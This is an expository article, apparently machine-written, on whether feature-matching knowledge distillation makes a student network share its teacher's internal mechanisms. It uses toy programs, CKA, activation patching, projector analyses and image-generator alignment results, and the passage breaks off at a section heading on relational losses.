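# Whether feature-matching distillation gives a student its teacher's internal mechanisms

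## What feature distillation is, and what sharing a mechanism would mean

Knowledge distillation is a family of methods for training one neural network, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. The student is usually smaller, because the main use is compression. A large network costs a lot to run, and a student with a fraction of its parameters can often keep most of its accuracy. Buciluă, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil described the approach in 2006, and Hinton, Vinyals and Dean named it in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). Some teams distil for other reasons. In *KD4MT* (2026), de Gibert, Attieh and colleagues reviewed 105 papers on machine translation and found that teacher and student had equal numbers of parameters almost half the time.

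Each layer of a neural network takes a list of numbers from the layer before it and passes a new list on. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers, and the numbers they produce for a given input are their activations, or features. The simplest form of distillation trains the student to match only the teacher's outputs. Feature-matching distillation also trains the student's activations at chosen layers to resemble the teacher's.

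That second demand invites an inference: if the features match, the student probably works out its answers the way the teacher does. The alternative is that the student has met the demand and does something else. "The way the teacher does" here means the teacher's mechanism, the causal steps by which a network turns an input into an output. (Wu and colleagues (2024) use the same word for something one can observe from outside, the way outputs respond to counterfactual inputs.)

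### Matching outputs

A classifier ends in a list of raw scores called logits, one per class. The softmax function turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/\tau)}$$

Here $\tau$ is the temperature. At $\tau = 1$ the formula gives ordinary probabilities. Higher values flatten the distribution, which makes the small probabilities large enough to affect training. The ratios between these small probabilities show how the teacher groups things. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, a classifier will very rarely mistake a BMW for a garbage truck, but that mistake is still many times more likely than mistaking it for a carrot.

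Output distillation trains the student to minimise the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two softened distributions, $p^{\tau}_{t}$ for the teacher and $p^{\tau}_{s}$ for the student:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KD}} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[ D_{\text{KL}}\big(p^{\tau}_{t}(x) \,\|\, p^{\tau}_{s}(x)\big)\right], \qquad D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The divergence is zero exactly when the two distributions are the same. When correct labels are available, one usually adds the ordinary classification loss at temperature 1 and multiplies the distillation term by $\tau^2$, because that term's gradients shrink as $1/\tau^2$. For a language model, the classes are the tokens in the vocabulary, and the loss is summed over every position in the text.

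Hinton and colleagues trained a teacher network on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and it made 67 errors on the test set. A smaller student network made 146 errors when trained without the teacher and 74 when trained with it. They also trained a student on data with every 3 removed. After they corrected a single bias term, it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set.

The teacher's outputs therefore contain a good deal of information about how it generalises. Matching them does not require the student to match the teacher's internals, and the method's inventors intended this. They define a network's knowledge as its learned mapping from inputs to outputs, independent of any particular set of parameters, so two networks with nothing in common internally can hold the same knowledge in this sense. There is also no settled theory of why distillation works, as Wang and Yoon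 (2020) acknowledge in *Knowledge Distillation and Student-Teacher Learning for Visual Intelligence*.

### Matching features

Feature matching began as a remedy for a training problem. Gou, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Knowledge Distillation*, a survey of the field, point out that output distillation gives the intermediate layers no supervision of their own, which matters a great deal when the student is deep. The remedy is to add a term for the hidden layers:

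$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{out}} + \lambda \sum_{(l,m)} d\Big( r_l\big(h_s^{l}(x)\big),\; h_t^{m}(x) \Big)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{out}}$ is the output loss, $h_s^{l}(x)$ is the activation of the student's layer $l$ on input $x$, and $h_t^{m}(x)$ is that of the teacher's layer $m$. The second term is the matching loss, and its sum runs over the pairs of layers the engineer has chosen to match. The distance $d$ is typically a squared difference or a cosine distance, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of matching relative to the output loss. The map $r_l$, called the projection or projector, maps student features into the teacher's feature space, because the two layers usually differ in width. Most methods train it along with the student and discard it afterwards. FitNets, the first method of this type, had all these parts.

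Gou and colleagues write the loss more generally, with a transformation on the teacher's side too, so that it can compare summaries of the features. The main families differ in what they compare:

- Direct feature losses compare the activation vectors themselves, one example at a time.
- Relational losses compare how similar the examples in a batch are to one another inside each network.
- Attention losses compare maps of where each network concentrates, over an image or over a sentence.

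Which teacher layer should guide which student layer is an open question in all three families.

### Four senses in which a student can be like its teacher

Calling a student "like" its teacher may mean that the two give the same outputs on the kind of data used in training. It may also be a claim about information, that whatever one can work out from the teacher's layer, one can also work out from the student's. A stronger claim, about geometry, is that examples lie in the same pattern of distances and angles in both layers. A claim about causal roles is that corresponding parts of the two networks have corresponding effects on what comes after them. People easily confuse these claims, but only the last is about mechanism.

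Two small programs each take three digits $x$, $y$, $z$ and return their sum. Program A computes $s = x + y$, stores it, and returns $s + z$. Program B also computes and stores $s = x + y$, but it reads $s$ only to raise an alarm if the value exceeds 100. It computes its answer by adding $y$ and $z$, then adding $x$. The programs produce the same output and store the same value for every triple of digits, so we can't tell them apart by observing $s$.

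An intervention will distinguish the two programs. If we run both on (1, 2, 3) but overwrite $s$ with 9, its value on (4, 5, 6), Program A returns 12, while Program B still returns 6. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) use the same arithmetic in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* to introduce the interchange intervention. This replaces a network's internal state on one input with its state on another, then checks whether the output changes as a hypothesis about the state's role predicts. They also construct a small network in which a value can be read perfectly from a place that has no influence on the output.

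Researchers usually read out information from a network with a probe, a small model that learns to predict a property from a layer's activations. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) argues that a probe's success is not evidence for or against the network's use of that property. It proposes deleting the property from the representation and checking whether the network's behaviour gets worse. In its experiments, the properties that probes predicted best were not reliably the ones that mattered for the task. This point is now standard, and *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) cites the paper in a discussion that leads to testing claims about use with interventions.

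A fuller notion of information does not close the gap. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) shows that if two layers are alike in what they preserve of the whole input, they are alike for every deterministic task that can be derived from that input. The paper calls this second likeness "functional", but it still describes what one could extract from a layer, and Program B's stored sum passes the same test.

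The geometry of a network's hidden activations can also change without changing its function, and vice versa, and there are exact results on this for linear networks. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, study networks with two layers and no nonlinearity, $\hat{y} = W_2 W_1 x$, where the hidden activation is $h = W_1 x$. For any invertible matrix $Q$, replacing $W_1$ with $QW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2Q^{-1}$ leaves the output the same for every input but changes the hidden activations to $Qh$. This allows so much freedom that they could choose a perfect solution to their task whose hidden activations, when plotted, drew an elephant. Conversely, changing $W_2$ but not $W_1$ changes the function while keeping the hidden activations the same.

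This freedom has limits. Among perfect solutions, those with the smallest weights all share one pattern of similarities between examples. Braun and colleagues also find that a network must adopt a representation tied to the task if its output is to withstand noise in its parameters, but not if it only has to withstand noise in its inputs. Training may therefore push real networks towards similar geometry more often than the algebra requires. Their proofs cover only linear networks, though their simulations suggest that the principle carries over to nonlinear ones.

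### A score for geometry

The most common measure of shared geometry is centered kernel alignment, or CKA, which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced for comparing networks. Run the same $n$ examples through both networks. Let $X$ be the matrix of activations from one layer, with a row for each example and a column for each neuron, and let $Y$ be the matrix from the other layer. Subtract from each column its mean. Linear CKA is then

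$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|Y^{\top}X\|_F^2}{\|X^{\top}X\|_F\,\|Y^{\top}Y\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$, the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The numerator equals the sum of products between corresponding entries of $XX^{\top}$ and $YY^{\top}$. Each of these is an $n \times n$ table of similarities between examples, so CKA amounts to the cosine of the angle between the two tables. It runs from 0 to 1. The general version allows other measures of similarity between examples: with $K$ and $L$ as the two tables and $H$ as the matrix that centres them,

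$$\text{CKA}(K,L) = \frac{\text{HSIC}(K,L)}{\sqrt{\text{HSIC}(K,K)\,\text{HSIC}(L,L)}}, \qquad \text{HSIC}(K,L) = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(KHLH)}{(n-1)^2}$$

Because the tables are $n \times n$ whatever the width of the layers, CKA can compare a narrow student with a wide teacher without a projection. Rotating or reflecting the activation space, reordering the neurons, or multiplying all activations by the same constant does not change CKA, but other invertible linear maps do. Suppose a layer has two uncorrelated neurons of equal variance, and we multiply the first neuron's activation by ten and divide its outgoing weights by ten. The network still computes the same function, but the CKA between the old layer and the new one is about 0.71.

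Kornblith and colleagues chose this sensitivity deliberately, for two reasons. An index that ignores every invertible linear map cannot distinguish between representations once a layer has at least as many neurons as there are examples, and the relative scale of directions affects how networks train. But CKA does not settle whether two networks share a mechanism. A low score does not prove that they compute differently, and Programs A and B would score a perfect 1 because their stored values are identical, even though their mechanisms differ.

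*Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) lists CKA among the most widely used measures for comparing representations. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) states formally that a score computed on a finite set of examples is guaranteed to hold only for the sampled activations, unless those examples happen to determine the representation over the whole task.

### Tests for causal roles

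*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) surveys two kinds of similarity measures, those that compare inner activations and those that compare output behaviour. Neither kind measures an activation's causal role, because finding out what would happen if an activation were different requires changing it.

Most such experiments use transformers, the architecture behind current language models. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which transforms the content at each position separately.

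Ablation replaces a component's activation with a mean or corrupted value to see what depends on it. For example, replacing a head's output with its average over many sentences with random names removes the information about which name the head was carrying but keeps the information that it was carrying a name. The crudest variant uses zeros. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found that zeros gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the average value. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports the objection that both zeros and means take a network too far from any state it could really be in.

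Activation patching avoids much of that trouble by copying an activation from one run into another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives an example in which researchers save a network's activations on "The Louvre is in". They then run the network on "The Colosseum is in", replace one layer's activations with the saved ones, and check whether "Paris" becomes more likely relative to "Rome".

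Copying activations from a clean run into a corrupted one tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and copying the other way tests whether it is necessary. If a result needs two components at once, restoring either one alone achieves nothing, but breaking either one destroys the result. Some networks also contain backup heads, which take over part of a task when the usual head fails and so make that head look less important than it is. Heimersheim and Nanda add that a patching result applies only to the distribution of prompts used to produce it.

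A circuit is a small set of attention heads and MLP layers that have been shown, through interventions, to carry out a given task. The best-known example is a set of 26 attention heads that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model. Together, these heads complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Roughly, some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others suppress attention to the repeated name, and the last group copies the remaining name. This account is incomplete, since the circuit failed the most demanding tests Wang and colleagues ran, and they left the role of the MLPs largely unexamined.

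Circuits also depend on the procedure that finds them. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) defines a circuit as a sparse subset of components that recovers much of the network's performance under a specified intervention and evaluation. Comparing a teacher's circuit with a student's therefore means little unless the same procedure produced both.

### From matched features to a shared mechanism

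The inference from "the features match" to "the mechanism is shared" needs four steps.

1. *Carried.* The student's layer carries the teacher's features.
2. *Used.* The student's later layers use those features as the teacher's later layers do.
3. *Computed the same way.* The student's earlier layers compute the features as the teacher's earlier layers do.
4. *Holding on new inputs.* All of this remains true on inputs outside the training data.

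Program B fails at the second step. An example that fails at the third is Program C, which looks up $x + y$ in a table of a hundred entries, one for each pair of digits, and then adds $z$. It stores the same $s$ as Program A and uses it in the same way, but it never adds $x$ to $y$. It also fails at the fourth step, because the table has no entry for 12 + 5.

A matching loss at one layer directly measures only the first step, and only on the training data, because it is computed from the student's and teacher's activations on the training examples. An engineer could rewire everything above the matched layer in the student without changing the matching loss. The weights below that layer affect the loss only through the activations they produce, so an adder and a lookup table that produce the same activations get the same score.

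The output loss supplies part of what is missing, but it does not guarantee shared use. Suppose that both losses reach zero and that all information passes through the matched layer. Then student and teacher go from matching features to the same answer on every training input. But the projection may read one part of the student's layer while the later layers compute the answer from another, as in Program B. The agreement also covers only activations that training inputs produce, whereas an ablation or a patch creates new ones. And the two networks may get from the matched layer to the output in different ways. Matching several layers leaves less room for the networks to differ, but it still leaves open how each one gets from one matched layer to the next. In practice, the losses do not reach zero, and a small average error can hide a large one in a direction that has little variance but strongly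 affects the output.

Students may not diverge from their teachers in practice, since imitating the teacher's computation may be the easiest way to reproduce its features, particularly for a student that starts from a copy of some of the teacher's layers. Only experiments can settle whether students diverge, and each step needs a different test: similarity scores or probes for the first, interventions on the matched layer for the second, interventions on later layers for the third, and all of these tests repeated on unfamiliar inputs for the fourth.

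Whether a student shares its teacher's mechanisms matters to anyone who has studied the teacher's internals and wants to rely on the results for the student. It may matter little to someone who only wants a cheap and accurate classifier. Such studies take a lot of work. Haskins and Adams (2025), in *Distilled Circuits*, note that the work of testing connections between components can grow with the square of the number of components. If all four steps hold, an analyst who has found the heads responsible for some behaviour in the teacher knows what to look for in the student, and can expect it to fail where the teacher fails. If they do not hold, the analyst has to start again. Haskins and Adams warn that a student may reproduce its teacher's predictions through different mechanisms and be less robust as a result, and summary scores may not reveal this. In *What Survives Distillation?*, Faumi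 and Sumanathilaka (2026) measured an average CKA of 0.921 between GPT-2 and its six-layer student DistilGPT-2, but found that the student lacked the teacher's circuit for choosing between Mary and John. DistilGPT-2 was trained by output distillation rather than feature matching.

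## Matching features through a learned projection

In 2014, networks with many narrow layers seemed a promising way to get good accuracy with little computation, but they often failed to learn from labels, and training them on a teacher's outputs gave only limited help. *FitNets* (Romero, Ballas and colleagues, 2014) gave such students an extra training target at a middle layer.

### The FitNets recipe

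The target is the output of a hidden layer in the teacher, which Romero and colleagues call a hint. The student layer that learns from it is the guided layer. They chose the middle layer of each network. The projector, which they call the regressor, sits on top of the guided layer and predicts the hint. Training has two stages:

1. Train the student's layers up to the guided layer, together with the regressor, to minimise
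$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{hint}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big\|\,u_h(x) - r\big(v_g(x)\big)\big\|^2$$
where $u_h(x)$ is the hint, $v_g(x)$ is the output of the guided layer and $r$ is the regressor.
2. Drop the regressor and the hint loss, and train the whole student on the true labels and the teacher's softened outputs.

For image networks, the regressor is a convolution, which applies the same small set of weights at every position. A fully connected map would need a separate weight for every pair of positions and channels.

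On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a 19-layer student with about 2.5 million parameters reached 91.61% accuracy, while its teacher, with about 9 million, reached 90.18%. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, a student with about 8% of its teacher's parameters had an error of 1.9% when it learned from labels only, 0.65% with output distillation and 0.51% with hints, compared with 0.55% for the teacher. Hints had a larger effect on depth. With a budget of 30 million multiplications per image, Romero and colleagues could train networks of up to five layers with labels alone, seven with output distillation and thirteen with hints.

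These accuracies are now outdated, but the learned map is still in use. TinyBERT, a compressed version of the language model BERT, was trained to match BERT's hidden states through one.

FitNets gives little reason to expect a shared mechanism. Nothing in the second stage of training preserves the match, so the features may have drifted by the end. Romero and colleagues describe the starting point as the only difference between hint training and output distillation. Also, the CIFAR-10 student matched its eleventh layer to the teacher's second, so its earlier layers can't have repeated the teacher's computation layer for layer.

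### What a matching loss of zero implies

Most later methods keep the matching loss throughout training, which makes the question harder. Take the best possible case, with a linear projector $W$ and a matching loss of exactly zero:

$$W h_s(x) = h_t(x) \quad \text{for every training input } x$$

The teacher's features are then linearly readable from the student's layer. If a linear probe $p$ reads a property from the teacher's layer, $pW$ reads the same property from the student's layer. This establishes the first of the four steps, at least on the training data.

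The equation lets the student choose its own coordinates. For any invertible matrix $Q$, a student with features $Qh_s$ and projector $WQ^{-1}$ has the same loss, so the student can represent a feature at a thousandth of its size in the teacher and let the projector scale it up. The student can also add any multiple of a direction $n$ to its activations without changing the loss if $Wn = 0$. Such directions must exist when the student's layer is wider than the teacher's, and they can exist in narrower layers too.

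A small example shows what can go into an ignored direction. The teacher's hidden state is a pair of bits $(a, b)$, and its later layers compute $a$ XOR $b$, which is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they agree. The student's hidden state is $(a, b, s)$. Here $s$ is a cue in the input, perhaps a mark in the corner of an image, that happens to equal $a$ XOR $b$ in all the training data. The student's later layers simply return $s$. The projector is

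$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

| | $a$ | $b$ | $s$ | Teacher's output | Student's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Training | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Training | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Training | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| New input | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The hint loss and the output loss are both zero on the training data, even though that data includes every combination of $a$ and $b$. On the new input, where the mark is missing, the two networks disagree. The student still represents $a$ and $b$ correctly, so the first step holds, but the second step fails because the student doesn't use them as the teacher does. An intervention can show this without a new input, since flipping $a$ inside the network always changes the teacher's answer but never the student's.

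Training could plausibly produce such a student. Reading $s$ takes a single weight, but XOR is not a linear function of $a$ and $b$, so computing it needs another nonlinear layer. More training data of the same kind would not help, because the output loss penalises the shortcut only on inputs where the cue and the answer differ. Function-consistent distillation, a later method, targets this gap by comparing the outputs that later layers compute from the features.

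### Matching just before the classifier

Many newer methods match the penultimate layer, which feeds the classifier. *Distilling Knowledge by Mimicking Features* (2020) argues that imitating the teacher's features at this layer works better than imitating its softened outputs, and recommends matching the feature vector's direction without constraining its length. This loses little classification accuracy, because changing the vector's length multiplies all the logits by the same number (ignoring biases) and leaves their order unchanged.

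The choice of layer affects how much a zero loss implies. The teacher in the XOR example could not exist at the penultimate layer, since only a linear map remains above it. Let the teacher's logits be $Vh_t$ and the student's $Uh_s$, again leaving out biases, as well as constants added to all logits, which softmax ignores. If both losses are zero, then on every training input

$$U h_s = V h_t = V W h_s$$

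If the training activations vary in every direction of the student's layer, then $U = VW$. In that case, the student's classifier uses the teacher's features exactly as the teacher's classifier does, and the second step holds. But $U = VW$ can fail when the student's features are redundant. Suppose the teacher's layer holds a single number $a$, the student's holds $(a, s)$, and $s$ equals $a$ throughout training. The student's activations then lie on a line, and its classifier can use $s$ instead of $a$ without increasing either loss.

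Matching the penultimate layer therefore comes closer than matching a middle layer to ensuring that the student uses the features as the teacher does, under conditions that real training meets only roughly. But nearly all the computation then happens before the matched layer, so the third step, computing the features in the same way, has to cover almost the whole network.

Matching a later layer has often given better accuracy. *Improved Feature Distillation via Projector Ensemble* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2022) compared methods on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, using two convolutional networks, ResNet50 as teacher and MobileNetV2 as student. The student reached 65.03% without a teacher, 63.16% with FitNets, and 69.81% with the paper's own method, which matches the penultimate layer. Whether FitNets helps depends on the set-up, however. For the same pair of architectures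 under heavier data augmentation, *Understanding the Role of the Projector in Knowledge Distillation* (Miles and Mikolajczyk, 2023) lists 68.54% with FitNets and 65.79% for the student alone.

### Students too narrow for their teachers

The XOR student had room to spare. The usual student has too little, and then the question is which features it leaves out. Suppose that the teacher's layer has four uncorrelated directions with variances 9, 4, 1 and 0.01, and the student's layer has a width of three. A linear projector can reproduce at most three directions, and the matching loss is lowest if the student keeps the largest three. The unmatched share of the variance is then

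$$\frac{0.01}{9 + 4 + 1 + 0.01} \approx 0.07\%$$

By this measure the match is nearly perfect. But the teacher's later layers may multiply the fourth direction by a hundred and base the decision on it, and the student's layer would then lack the one feature that matters. Keeping the fourth direction and dropping the third would raise the unmatched share to about 7%, a hundred times as much. That exchange may reduce the output loss, but it would increase the matching loss. If the teacher's features were rescaled to equal variance, dropping any of the four directions would increase the matching loss by the same amount, but the student might then use some of its capacity to match noise.

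There is only indirect evidence that small directions matter in practice. In *VkD*, Miles, Elezi and Deng (2024) trained a student to match only the teacher's largest principal components, the directions in which its features vary most. This student was less accurate than one that matched the teacher's full feature space. They suspect that the smaller components help distinguish classes, but they also suggest that gradients flow better in the larger space. They did not separate the two explanations.

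Narrowness is a more serious problem in vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and keep a vector, called a token, for each patch. Feature matching into a smaller vision transformer often improves accuracy only slightly and sometimes lowers it. Tian, Xu and Li (2025), in *From Per-Image Low-Rank to Encoding Mismatch*, looked for the cause in the last layer of CaiT-S24, a teacher with 196 patch tokens of 384 numbers each. They defined a feature's energy as the sum of its squared values and asked how many directions are needed to keep 95% of it.

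For about 99% of images, 61 directions are enough if they are chosen separately for each image. A single set that serves the same share of images needs 302, because each image occupies a small but different part of the space. A linear projector is the same for every image, so a narrow student needs a shared set. The student in the paper, DeiT-Tiny, is 192 wide. The paper reports that a shared set needs 167 directions to keep 80% of the energy in about 99% of images, and 247 to keep 90%. On more than 1% of images, the leading 192 shared directions therefore lose over 10% of the energy, compared with 0.07% in the toy example.

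Tian and colleagues also report that each token spreads its energy over nearly all available channels. This is weaker evidence because they measure the spread with a Fourier transform along the channels. Channels have no natural order, and numbers in arbitrary order tend to have a flat spectrum whatever they encode.

They tried two remedies. One keeps the projector after training, so that the classifier uses the features that the loss has matched. The other widens the student's last block to the teacher's width. On ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes, accuracy rose from 74.86% to 77.53% with the first remedy and to 78.23% with the second. Both changes also helped students trained without a teacher, so part of the gain comes from a better architecture and isn't evidence of closer imitation.

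*Distillation Dynamics* (2025) attributes the problem to the type of network. According to the paper, convolutional networks keep a compact code throughout, which a smaller network can copy, while vision transformers switch to a distributed code in their later layers. But Tian and colleagues found the same pattern in convolutional ResNets, where the features of each image lie in a small subspace that differs between images. They point out that common teacher-student pairs of ResNets have final layers of equal width (512 for ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, 2,048 for ResNet-50 and ResNet-101). This supports width as the explanation, although in their small test with FitNets, pairs of equal width did only modestly better than pairs of unequal width.

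Feature matching sometimes works with small vision transformers. Miles and colleagues used a convolutional teacher to raise the same student architecture's accuracy from 72.2% to 78.3%. They matched an average over the patches instead of each token separately.

### When the projector does the matching

If the projector can compute anything, a low matching loss is almost no evidence that the student has learned the teacher's features. For example, if the student's layer holds an unprocessed copy of the image and the projector is a deep network, training could turn the projector into a copy of the teacher's lower half. The loss would reach zero, but the student would have learned nothing, because the engineer discards the projector after training.

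Learning a map on the teacher's side as well creates another way to lower the loss without the student learning the teacher's features. If the loss is $\|r(h_s) - q(h_t)\|^2$ and training can change both $r$ and $q$, both maps can send every input to zero. A partial collapse, in which $q$ keeps only those teacher features that the student already has, is harder to notice. Methods with two learned maps need something to prevent both kinds of collapse, such as a loss that also requires different images to stay distinguishable. Chen and colleagues project only the student's features. They report that projecting the teacher's features works less well, and suggest that doing so disrupts the information in them.

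Ordinary projectors lie between a fixed map and a deep network. Miles and Mikolajczyk worked out what a linear one learns. With one example per row in the feature matrices $Z_s$ and $Z_t$, the loss is $\tfrac12\|Z_sW - Z_t\|^2$, and gradient descent changes the projector in the direction

$$\dot{W} = Z_s^{\top} Z_t - Z_s^{\top} Z_s W$$

The first term contains the correlations between student and teacher features, and the second contains those among the student's features. $W$ stops changing when it gives the ordinary least-squares prediction of the teacher's features from the student's. The student is trained only on the error of that prediction, so once a teacher feature is linearly readable from the student's features, however faintly, the matching loss provides no further training signal for it.

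They then followed the singular values of $W$, which measure how strongly it passes on each direction of the student's layer. With a ResNet-50 teacher and a ResNet-18 student, many singular values shrank towards zero during training. Real projectors can therefore learn to ignore directions like those in which the XOR student kept its cue. Normalising each feature over a batch of examples preserved more directions than scaling each vector to unit length, and gave better students. On a fifth of ImageNet, with a RegNet teacher and a MobileNetV2 student, accuracy was 50.89% without distillation, 52.91% with unit-length scaling and 56.09% with batch normalisation.

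One might expect the best results without a projector whenever the two layers have equal width. Chen and colleagues found otherwise on CIFAR-100, where they tested two pairs of convolutional networks with equal feature widths:

| Projector | ResNet32x4 to ResNet8x4 | VGG13 to VGG8 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 72.93% | 70.74% |
| None | 73.66% | 73.76% |
| One layer | 75.14% | 73.84% |
| Three one-layer projectors, averaged | 76.08% | 74.35% |
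| Two layers deep | 75.12% | 73.31% |
| Four layers deep | 74.30% | 72.73% |
| The teacher itself | 79.42% | 74.64% |

Using several shallow projectors side by side improves the student, but making a projector deeper makes the student worse, perhaps because a deep projector can fit the teacher's features by itself. Similarly, Miles and Mikolajczyk found that the larger the projector, the less its output correlates with its input, which suggests that the projector learns features that the student lacks.

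With a projector, the student was more accurate, even though its raw features ended up further from the teacher's than without one. Chen and colleagues think that direct matching makes the student overfit the teacher's features, which makes its own classes harder to separate. In a follow-up, *Understanding the Effects of Projectors in Knowledge Distillation* (2023), Chen, Wang and colleagues found that the projector also raised the CKA between the two layers on the training images. These findings are compatible because raw distance depends on which neuron represents what, while CKA ignores rotations. A projector lets the student arrange its examples as the teacher does, but in its own coordinates. Coordinates matter little for mechanism, so the greater raw distance is not evidence that the student has less of the teacher's mechanism.

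The follow-up also reports a projector absorbing a mismatch in output distillation, where the student's and teacher's outputs are already the same size and no projector is needed. Chen and colleagues added a linear projector between the student's logits and the loss, so the training loss reflected only the projected logits. They then split the loss into a part for the correct class and a part for the others. For the correct class, the loss was 0.825 after projection but 4.341 on the student's own logits, which are what remain once the projector is removed. A student trained without a projector scored 0.971. For the other classes, the student's own logits matched the teacher's slightly better than those of the student trained without a projector (1.014 against 1.093).

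### What a restricted projector secures

A defender of feature matching can reply that these are faults of loose projectors, and that a tighter one leaves more of the matching to the student. Miles, Elezi and Deng designed theirs for that purpose. If the student's layer is no wider than the teacher's, one can require $W^{\top}W = I$, so that the projector may rotate the student's features into the larger space but not stretch, squash or drop any direction. Inner products then survive the projection:

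$$(Wh)^{\top}(Wh') = h^{\top}W^{\top}W h' = h^{\top}h'$$

$W$ keeps this form during training because it is computed from a matrix $A$ with $A^{\top} = -A$. The matrix exponential of $A$ is always orthogonal, and truncating it to the required dimensions gives $W$.

With DeiT-Tiny as the student and a convolutional RegNet as the teacher, this constraint alone raised ImageNet accuracy from 76.3% to 77.9%. Normalising the teacher's features as well raised it to 78.3%. Multi-layer projectors and ensembles of projectors beat a plain linear projector in short training runs, but the linear one overtook them in longer runs. Miles and colleagues attribute this to flexible projectors gradually learning representations that the student does not share. This reversal also limits what one can conclude from the success of ensembles on CIFAR-100.

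The constraint rules out the XOR student as it stands. If the teacher has a third, unused unit, its hidden state is $(a, b, 0)$ and the widths match. An orthogonal projector preserves length, so zero loss requires $a^2 + b^2 + s^2 = a^2 + b^2$, which means $s$ must be zero. More generally, zero loss through an orthogonal projector means that the two layers have the same inner products between examples, and therefore a linear CKA of 1. On the training data, the student then has the teacher's features at their original scale with nothing added, which is the strictest form of the first step.

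Matching features through a learned projection supports the second step but doesn't guarantee it. In practice the loss stays above zero, and a student that holds the cue $s$ at a hundredth of its size incurs a loss of at most 0.005% of the average squared length of the teacher's features. Later layers can then multiply the cue by a hundred to restore it. Even if the cue is absent, different functions can compute the same answers from the same features. For example, $a + b - 2ab$ and $|a - b|$ both compute XOR on bits, but an ablation that replaces both bits with their mean of 0.5 gives 0.5 under the first formula and 0 under the second.

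The third step is untouched, since an adder and a lookup table still get the same score.

Miles and Mikolajczyk found that matching a teacher's final features also made a student's earlier layers behave more like the teacher's. Convolutional networks are largely translation equivariant, meaning that shifting the image shifts their features by the same amount. Transformers don't have this property built in. For a block of attention layers $\phi$ and a shift $T$, they measured the failure of equivariance as $\|\phi(Tx) - T\phi(x)\|^2$. It was 1.52 in the transformer DeiT-S trained without distillation, and 0.04 in a student that had matched a convolutional teacher's final features. The matching loss doesn't require this change, so the result counts against the view that students learn only what the loss requires. But many different computations are equivariant, and CivT-S, a student trained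 with a different distillation method, had already reached 0.13. The low score therefore doesn't show that the student's attention layers compute the same features as the teacher's convolutions by the same steps.

### Alignment in image generators

Image generators now use learned projectors in a setting where teacher and student plainly work differently. A diffusion transformer learns to remove noise from images, and produces a new image by starting from pure noise. *Representation Alignment for Generation* (2024) introduced REPA, which pulls the hidden state of such a network on a noisy image towards the features that a pretrained vision encoder, such as DINOv2, computes from the clean image. As *U-REPA* (2025) sets out, the method adds to the generator's usual loss a term that rewards similarity patch by patch:

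$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{gen}} - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \text{sim}\big(y^{[n]},\, g(h^{[n]})\big)\right]$$

Here $y^{[n]}$ is the encoder's feature for patch $n$, $h^{[n]}$ is the generator's, and $g$ is the projector, a small MLP. The encoder stays fixed.

With REPA, a generator reached an FID of 7.9 on ImageNet after 400,000 training steps, more than 17.5 times faster than the same model without it. FID, the Fréchet inception distance, compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better. Aligning only the first few blocks was enough, which leaves the later blocks to model fine detail.

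The benefit cannot come from the encoder and generator fully sharing a mechanism. The encoder receives a clean image and the generator a noisy one, so their earlier layers perform different tasks. The encoder also doesn't generate images, so its later layers can't serve as a model for the generator's. REPA's benefit comes only from the first step, and only from part of it. *Supply the Global, Supervise the Local* (2026) aligned separate parts of the encoder's features and found that most of the gain comes from the part that varies within an image, rather than the part that describes the image as a whole.

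The choice of projector matters here too, but the most restricted one does not give the best results. *What matters for Representation Alignment* (2025) reports that REPA's MLP loses spatial information between the encoder and the generator, and that a simple convolution preserves more of it and improves the images. In tests for the generator *PixelU* (2026), a convolution beat both an MLP and a linear map, and the best configuration lowered FID from 30.88 without alignment to 26.86. A projector's size is therefore a poor guide to its effect, which depends on the kind of structure it passes on.

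*Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers* (2026) argues that continued feature matching may hold the generator back late in training, when it has to learn details that the encoder discards.

Alignment makes a generator resemble its teacher mostly at the pair of layers it targets. *What Visual Generators Need from Teachers* (2026) measured how much of the gap between generator blocks and teacher layers had closed, relative to a generator trained without alignment. The gap closed by 0.49 between the targeted pair, the generator's sixth block and the teacher's twelfth layer, and by at most 0.27 between any other pair.

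## Matching relations between examples

Relational losses compare how the examples in a batch are arranged inside the teacher and the student. The two networks' layers can differ in width, so no projector is needed, and therefore none can do part of the matching for the student. *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026) describes such losses as especially useful when the two architectures differ substantially.

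### Distances and angles

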